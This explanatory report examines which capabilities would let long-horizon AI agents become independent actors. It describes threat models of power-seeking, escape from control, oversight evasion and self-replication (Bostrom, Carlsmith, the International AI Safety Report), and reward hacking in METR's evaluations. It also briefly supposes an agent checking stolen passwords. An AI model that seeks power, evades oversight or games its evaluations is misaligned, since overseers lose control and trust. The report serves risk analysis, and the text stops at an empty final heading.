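# Long-Horizon Autonomous AI as a New Kind of Actor: The Capabilities It Would Need

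## Tools, agents and actors: the terms and where the question comes from

Long-horizon autonomous AI means AI systems that can pursue a goal through many dependent steps, over days, weeks or months, without a person directing each step. While a chatbot waits for a new request after each answer, such a system can rent computers, write to strangers and change its plan when something fails, all between human checks. At some level of ability, governments and companies might have to consider its next move roughly as they consider a rival firm's or a foreign state's. Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, raised this possibility with a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He warned that a sufficiently advanced AI might come to count as "an independent actor on the global stage", for instance by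 breaking out of its confines and operating across the internet.

Whether anything could fit that description depends a good deal on what it can do, and people have been listing the necessary abilities since at least 2014. The lists are easier to understand once a few terms are defined.

### How a model becomes an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send an email. To make an agent, programmers wrap the model in ordinary software, which they call a harness or scaffolding.

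Suppose the goal is to find out why an online shop's payment page has stopped working. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of tools it may request: read a file, run a command, search the web. The model's output requests one, for example to read the error log. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which produces the next request. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the harness reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

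Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. The programmer Simon Willison similarly defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The loop is powerful because it gives the model feedback. If the agent's first fix to a program fails, the error message is added to the text the model reads, so the second attempt can differ. Anthropic contrasts this with a workflow, where a programmer fixes the order of steps beforehand (one call to the model drafts an advertisement, the next translates it). In an agent, the model's own output determines the next step, so nobody can write out the steps in advance.

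Memory is a problem on long tasks because they involve more text than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. Anthropic's engineers wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An agent on a long task therefore needs something outside the model that carries over between sessions, such as files and progress notes. Anthropic also reports that models retrieve information less precisely as the text within a window grows, so designers have to choose what to show the model at each step.

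These arrangements quickly become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit. The engineers compensated by adding resets to the harness, but they warn that such fixes rely on assumptions about a model's weaknesses that stop being true as models improve. An ability therefore belongs to the model and its harness together, and a test with a poorly designed harness can understate what the same model would do in a better one.

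"Agent" still has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion in computer science back to the 1970s and notes that even the leading companies differ. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model directing its own process. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

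The second is much closer to what matters for long-horizon autonomy. In this report, an AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A tool, like a calculator or a translation program, does one thing when someone uses it. An actor is an entity whose own choices others must anticipate, bargain with, deter or constrain. States, companies and ransomware gangs are all actors. A coding agent that works on a bug overnight is, on any ordinary view, an agent but not an actor. What would make an AI system an actor is disputed, and the question involves law and philosophy as well as ability.

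### Ability, independence and whose goals

Discussions of "autonomous AI" tend to conflate what a system can do, how long it can act without direction, and whose goals it serves, though these can easily vary independently.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a design decision. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised, even though it can do very little. Another agent may have a web browser and a dozen other tools but little autonomy, because it stops to ask its user before every action. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help, to observer, who can do little except press the emergency stop.

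In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil built the same separation into a company's rules. They rate each agent on two scales, one for what it could do and one for what the company allows it to do, and the first rating sets a ceiling on the second. Human organisations already separate the two when an employee who is able to sign a contract still needs approval. At the highest permitted level, which they nickname "mind off", people set policies and the agent acts within them without step-by-step supervision. The organisation that delegated the authority remains accountable.

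This is sensible management, but permission is easy to change. An owner can drop the approval step in an afternoon, whereas new ability requires a better model or harness. Permission is also a poor guide to competence, since an agent allowed to work alone for a month may have lost track of its task by the second day. The time horizon is a better guide. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured in skilled human working time rather than how long the model runs. Evaluators estimate it from tasks with known human completion times.

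Whether a system runs unattended is also a separate question from whose goals it serves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word "principal", which has a long history in law and economics, for the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. An unattended agent might serve its principal faithfully for a month without hearing from them, as a fund manager does, or it might depart from its instructions in the first ten minutes.

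The question of goals matters in practice because a willing owner pays the cloud bill, opens accounts in a real name, passes the identity checks and restarts the program when it crashes. A system that no one directs has to manage all of this itself, possibly while people are trying to switch it off. A model good enough to run a profitable scam for a criminal might therefore still be unable to keep itself running without one.

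Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, discuss the ownerless case as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen because someone directs a system to undermine control, out of malice, a belief that AI should be free of human control, or attachment to a particular chatbot. It could also happen because the system is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what its developers or users intend. An owner might also start an agent, leave a payment card on file and lose interest, which would fall between these two cases. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires not only the ability to undermine control but also a propensity to use that ability harmfully and a setting that gives the system an opportunity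 to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary skills or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

### Bostrom's superpowers and Carlsmith's three conditions

The best-known early list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers what an AI would need in order to take control of the world. The sixth chapter names six "cognitive superpowers", which an online reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, sets out along with their uses:

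- intelligence amplification, with which the AI improves its own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

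Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his scenario, an AI improves itself until it has all six superpowers, prepares in secret while seeming friendly, and then acts in the open. An AI system could become an actor in the sense above with far weaker capabilities, since criminal gangs are actors and none of them outperforms the rest of civilisation at anything.

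*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set a lower threshold and added conditions of a different kind. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to identify the type of system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. Such a system needs three properties.

The first condition, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition.

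The second, agentic planning, means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies because it chooses moves by working out where they lead. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify if it is only producing text and has no objective that the plan serves.

AlphaGo does not meet the third condition, strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system can predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it uses those predictions in its plans.

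Carlsmith wants all three together because power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner that understands this has a reason to seek power whatever its objective is. That would make it a different kind of hazard from a failing machine. Fallout from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system could also work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith thought it about 65% likely that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at around 5%, and a year later raised it to over 10%.

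The table sets the two lists beside the more recent one that Bengio and colleagues give for loss of control.

| Kind of skill | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | Technology research | Scientific research; engineering | Not listed |
| Influence over people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion; deception; theory of mind |
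| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Hacking | Not listed separately |
| Planning | Strategizing | Strategy; agentic planning as a separate condition | Agentic capabilities |
| Knowledge of its own position | Not listed | Strategic awareness, a separate condition | Situational awareness |
| Earning money | Economic productivity | Not listed separately | Not listed |
| Improving itself | Intelligence amplification | Not listed | Not listed |
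| Escaping control and persisting | A use of manipulation and hacking | Not listed | Oversight evasion; autonomous replication and adaptation |

The 2026 list looks different because it covers a narrower question, how a system could get out of human control and stay out. Bostrom and Carlsmith asked where power comes from, and their lists overlap closely. Both include research, engineering, persuasion and hacking, though Bostrom counts engineering as part of technology research.

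### Why the same skills recur

AI has played chess better than people for decades, but nobody considers chess skill a route to power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on risks from advanced AI, explains in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* why some skills are more useful for gaining power than others. A wide variety of goals are best served by acquiring resources and building infrastructure, and electrical engineering helps with that far more than impressionist painting does.

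The recurring skills all turn thinking into influence over the world. Research yields knowledge that others lack, and engineering turns it into working products that people will pay for or depend on. Persuasion gets other people to contribute their labor, money or formal approval. Hacking gives access to other people's machines and accounts. Much of this work takes in and produces text or code, so a system without a body can do a large part of it over a network.

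One skill can also substitute for another. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that an AI with no talent for improving itself could persuade human researchers to improve it, or hire them with money from hacking or honest work. If that is right, a system needs to be very good at only one or two of the listed skills, and competent enough in the rest to use those strengths to make up for its weaknesses.

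The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that the much bigger growth in brains before humans had no such effect, and wondered whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith concedes that the skills that bring power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. Persuasion, for example, is less useful among people who have learned to distrust messages from strangers, as is hacking against well-defended networks.

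Eric Drexler objected to the picture of AI as a single agent. In a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he argued that AI development was heading towards a broad collection of services, including services that develop new services, guided by human goals. On that view, all the skills in the table could exist at a very high level without any one system using them for its own ends. Carlsmith accepts that many valuable tasks may not need planning or strategic awareness, but he expects pressure towards both, because they are useful and because training may produce them anyway. The two disagree about whether the skills will come with a planner, which can't be determined from a table of skills.

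### What "global infrastructure" covers

Skills give an actor influence only if it has channels for using them. For an AI system, these are mostly networks and markets that people and companies already use every day. Five of them matter most.

An AI system needs processors to keep running, and cloud computing lets a customer rent them by the hour from a distant data centre without owning a building or meeting the seller. Payment systems, which include bank transfers, cards and cryptocurrencies, could let an AI system receive and spend money. Communications, which include email, telephone and social media, give access to billions of people, few of whom can be sure who or what is contacting them.

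Software supply is less familiar. Most programs include code that strangers wrote and published for anyone to use, and they update automatically, so one change in a popular component can reach a great many machines. Labour markets matter because many tasks still require a body or a legal identity. Through an online freelance platform, a client who exists only as an account can pay someone to collect a parcel, plug in a server or sign a form.

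A system can be connected to these networks without being free to use them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's access, the channels and resources within its reach, from its permissions, such as authority to run code, start a financial transaction or open an account. They also consider how critical the system's surroundings are. A customer-service chatbot has few opportunities to act, while an agent that controls cloud servers could create new computing resources or copy out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Banks and cloud providers often ask customers to identify themselves before opening an account. A willing owner can get an agent past this step in minutes, but a system without one has to find another way.

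## Working for weeks without supervision

Suppose a small wholesaler asks an agent to move ten years of accounts from one bookkeeping program to another within four weeks. The agent exports records, writes code to convert them, compares totals and emails the old program's supplier about a field that nobody can explain. No single step is very hard, but it is hard to coordinate hundreds of them without supervision.

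An agent working for a month has to keep pursuing its original goal throughout. By the third week of converting invoices, nearly all the text it reads may concern a problem with one date format. If it gets the dates right while invoices go missing, it has drifted from its goal without making any obvious mistake. The agent also has to keep accurate notes from one session to the next, including what it tried and dropped, and why. If it records that the 2019 invoices are finished when half of them failed to convert, that note does more harm than no note, since every later session will build on it.

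Over so many steps, the agent is certain to make some errors, so it has to be able to notice them. A crash is easy to notice because it produces an error message, but a tax rate from the wrong year produces plausible totals. To recover, the agent has to trace the wrong figure back to its cause and redo everything that relied on it. Slow feedback is a separate difficulty. The agent has to choose a layout for the new accounts long before the wholesaler knows whether they suit the business, which may not be until the annual tax return is due. No test can settle that choice in advance, so the agent has to use judgement.

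METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the best-known way of measuring how well they handle long tasks. Its measure excludes work that is long only because it combines many separate short tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

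### How METR derives a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon because scores on AI tests had no clear meaning outside the tests. A score of 60% on a set of programming puzzles is hard to relate to real work, but most people have some idea of what a two-hour job is.

METR first times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the AI model in a harness on the same tasks, six times each. Software marks each run as a success or a failure, and human reviewers check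 suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the job.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, give METR's original formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the model's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. A more capable model has a larger α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one minute to two lowers the log odds by the same amount as going from one hour to two.

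At p = 0.5 the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂ t = α/β. The 50% time horizon is therefore 2^(α/β). For example, if t is in minutes, α = 4.83 and β = 0.7, the horizon is about 120 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary widely from task to task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern matters when an agent can retry its failures.

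### The November 2026 update

In 2023 GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes. By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

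METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information for both figures, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the leading models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

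A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. METR's first estimate, for models from 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. At the new pace, a horizon of one work week (40 hours) would grow to a work month (160 hours) in a little over seven months. The pace has been hard to predict. In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100. A horizon of 40 hours in November falls between the two forecasts.

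These figures mostly describe verifiable tasks, whose results software can check quickly. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

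The evaluation-design task is a good stand-in for the choices that come up in weeks of unsupervised work. A poor evaluation can look thorough and run without errors, and its weakness may show only when researchers try to learn something from it. METR rated the models' designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and there is no measured doubling time for judgement. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

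Training methods probably explain part of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can grade thousands of attempts quickly. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where grading a single attempt could take a year and experts might disagree about the grade.

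### From one week to four

An agent's 50% chance of completing a week's work is not enough to predict its chance of completing a month's work, or the length of task an owner could safely leave to it, because both depend on how failures accumulate.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, examines in detail. Ord observed that METR's early data fit a constant failure rate well. On this model, an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work, counted in human time, however far into the task it is. If it has a one-in-two chance of getting through H hours, it has a one-in-four chance of getting through 2H hours and a one-in-eight chance of getting through 3H. In general:

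p = 2^(−t/H)

H is the 50% horizon, and it works like a half-life: the agent's chance of success halves with every H hours of work. If H is 40 hours, roughly the figure for the leading models in November 2026, the 80% horizon is 40 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 13 hours, and the 99% horizon is 35 minutes. A month of work is 160 hours, or four half-lives, so the agent finishes it one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time.

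Ord has since changed his mind. Later analysts added an exponent κ to the formula, making it p = 2^(−(t/H)^κ). When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when κ is below 1, it falls as a task goes on. Zhao cites Hamilton's estimate that κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and quotes Ord's conclusion in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The table shows the difference this makes for agents with a 40-hour horizon.

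| | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 11 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on 160 hours of work | 6% | 9% | 20% |

A lower κ makes an agent more likely to succeed at a month-long project but less reliable on short jobs. None of the three agents is reliable enough to work alone for a month in a single attempt.

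Zhao shows that the falling failure rate in METR's curve does not show that agents become more reliable as they work on a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 hours, and the failure rate stays constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds on 45% of 40-hour tasks and 25% of 160-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that matched the first figure would predict 4% for the second. The curve flattens because the agent keeps succeeding on easy tasks at lengths where it fails nearly all the hard ones. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's is compatible even with a failure rate that rises during a task.

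Zhao gave two open reasoning models a short and a long version of a task in which software could check each step. The long version had twice as many steps but began with the same ones. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those shared opening steps was lower in the long version. The largest part of the drop seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial and the models were not the strongest available, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that ten hours inside a month-long project are as easy as a ten-hour job on its own.

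### Splitting the work and checking it

People seldom do a month's work in one unbroken attempt. They divide it up and check each part before they build on it. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide this way, but a large project usually can be. For this reason, Cotra wonders in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* whether the idea of a time horizon begins to break down at several weeks of work.

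Under the earlier assumption of a constant failure rate with H = 40 hours, if the 160 hours are split into 16 parts of 10 hours each, the agent completes each part with probability 2^(−10/40), or 84%. Splitting helps only if each part is checked and the failures are retried, because without retries the chance of completing all 16 parts is 0.84^16, which is still 6%.

If the agent gets up to three tries at each part and the check is perfect, a part fails only when all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.159 cubed, or 0.4%. All 16 parts then succeed about 94% of the time. The retries add a modest amount of work, at most about 18% on average.

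Now suppose the check misses a fifth of failures. Each try has an 84.1% chance of being right, a 12.7% chance of failing and being caught, and a 3.2% chance of failing but passing the check. The chance that a part ends up right is 0.841 × (1 + 0.127 + 0.127²), or 96.2%. The chance that all 16 parts end up right is about 53%.

Unlimited tries would raise the figure only to 55%, because an agent does not retry a part it believes is finished. If the check missed a tenth of failures instead of a fifth, three tries would be enough to reach 71%. For long projects, the ability to notice errors can therefore matter more than a longer horizon, and it is weakest in the kind of work where METR found models weakest. A test suite catches a broken program within seconds, but no comparable check exists for a bad research direction or an unwise choice of supplier.

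All of these calculations assume that the outcome of one try doesn't affect the next try or any other part, but real agents' tries are not independent. Zhao notes that Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on a task in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs were independent. When an agent fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail again for the same reason. If one part in twenty is beyond the agent however often it tries, the chance of finishing all 16 parts cannot exceed 44%, even with perfect checking. A different method, a different model or a person might get past such a part.

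The sums also hold only if somebody has divided the project sensibly and the finished parts fit together. In the wholesaler's case, the customer records and invoices could each pass every check and still use incompatible customer numbers. An agent working alone has to anticipate such a mismatch when it plans the project or find it once the parts are finished.

### How solid the horizon figures are

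The human times are the weakest part of the measurement for long tasks, because paying skilled people to spend a week on a test is expensive. The task suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which preceded the November update, had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Most human times in the new suite are also estimates, Faisal reports, so "a work week" partly reflects expert opinion about how long a person would have taken.

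In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because METR's average leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong as well.

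Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes people. Over most of the range, longer tasks are harder for the models, but between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people ten times as long are barely harder. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that two more doublings, from a week to a month, could be easier or harder than the last two.

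Decisions about the analysis also affect the figures. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The 80% horizon is less reliable because METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit the top and the middle of the curve separately. As a result, a model's 80% horizon could fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks (METR, 2026). *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. The same analysis fitted four growth trends to METR's data. They matched the past equally well but gave very different predictions, which is a good reason not to treat the month-long horizon in mid-2027 as a forecast.

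*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's chart probably understates the rate of progress, whereas other criticisms suggest that it flatters the models. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring 50% success at every length holds an AI system to a higher standard than the people it is replacing. The post estimates that models reach the level of METR's human testers on software tasks during 2026. Such results depend heavily on the choice of standard, as the absurd number in the post's title shows.

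### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success, and a newcomer can do them without knowing the company or its code. METR acknowledges this and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

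METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths. A critic replying in Transformer, an AI publication, doubts that these trends are independent support, arguing that many of the human times in those tests are also guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. If so, even a dozen such trends could share the same errors.

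The most direct challenge comes from Ramez Naam, an author and investor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses data that OpenAI and Google published on real research work inside the companies to estimate how long a task their models could do with 80% success. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI, as Faisal reports. Estimates based on METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would imply. If he is right about this slower growth, the doubling time, which survived ErnestScribbler's check, may hold only for tasks like METR's.

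The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR had not measured all of these models, so Naam inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. He also compared them at 80% success, where METR's figures are least reliable. But even if a tenfold error in the 80% horizons had exaggerated the gap, a three- or fourfold gap would remain. The addendum to his article discusses three objections: that the index may be a poor basis for the estimates, that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of those from the two companies he studied, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The third could matter a great deal, because if nobody could do one in five of the tasks that employees hand over, no agent would reach 80% success at any task length.

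Other evidence is consistent with Naam's. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original suite. When Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Which horizon applies depends on the work. An agent that keeps a company's accounts can't avoid missing records and unwritten customs, so Naam's minutes are probably the better guide to how long it can work before someone should check on it. An agent with more freedom over its methods could favour work whose results it can check for itself, such as whether a stolen password opens an account or a payment has arrived. METR's week is the better guide for that kind of work.

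## Doing research, including research on AI

Research combines tasks whose results can be checked quickly with tasks that need judgement. Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants a model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. She has to choose that question over many others. She needs an idea, perhaps that the training data contains too few worked examples. To test it, she writes code, assembles new data and trains a small model on it. She then checks that any improvement isn't due to a bug or luck, and decides whether to pursue the idea, change it or drop it.

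At the end of 2026, AI systems do a good deal of the testing inside the leading AI companies, and they can produce remarkable ideas when someone has stated the problem precisely. They check results well when an exact check exists. They are much weaker at choosing questions and deciding what to do next, and people still do most of that work.

### Problems that come with a check

Mathematics suits AI systems because a proof is either right or wrong. The Jacobian conjecture is a long-standing claim in algebra, roughly that if a set of polynomial formulas meets a certain condition, another set of polynomial formulas can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify, but brute-force search would almost certainly have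 missed it.

In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. For some problems, a quantum computer needs to read exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions, it cannot have an advantage that large on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, has certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

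Later that month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total length. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had tried for decades to find one with both properties. The three credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

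Results like these make it hard to argue that models can only carry out ideas people give them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, which matter for cyber operations. But in all three mathematical cases, people had posed the problem long before and agreed it was important, so the model did not have to choose a question.

Checking can also take a lot of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. A proof checker would catch a sign error, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete formal version. Most other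 sciences have no such checker, so someone has to run the experiment again.

### Choosing what to work on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. Each question presents proposals for AI safety experiments, and the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. To make the answers reliable, the researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final set includes only the 92 pairs for which researchers were strongly confident in their judgement.

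The team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with these answers about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and random guessing would get 50%. With only 92 pairs, the standard error on a score of 60% is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found no improvement. The newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced the ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, scored below it.

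TASTE scores models on whether they agree with experts, not on whether they pick the project that would teach us more. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. That is unlikely to explain a score near chance, though, because a model with good judgement should agree with the experts more often than not. Kinniment and colleagues also saw models improve at designing evaluations within a year, which is some evidence of progress elsewhere.

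Companies' own records also suggest that people still choose the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sorts its agents' output into six kinds of research work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents produced more of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share alone would be weak evidence, because planning takes few words even when people do it, but OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

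AI systems are taking on the work of generating research ideas faster than the work of setting research priorities. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI interviewed its researchers for a second report in November. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The researchers still criticised agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that researchers would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

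### Why research on AI matters most

A better way to train AI models can improve a system's emails, code and planning all at once, while a new theorem in quantum computing does little for its ability to write persuasive emails. Researchers can also target a particular weakness. If agents lose track of long tasks, for example, researchers can build training tasks that reward keeping track. The improved model then helps with the next round of research.

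AI companies call this process recursive self-improvement. It resembles Bostrom's "intelligence amplification", except that for now the process includes a company's staff and data centres. Much of the work suits agents unusually well because it is writing code and running experiments on computers, and many of the experiments produce a score.

OpenAI reports that by September it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no humans involved.

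### What OpenAI's agents finish

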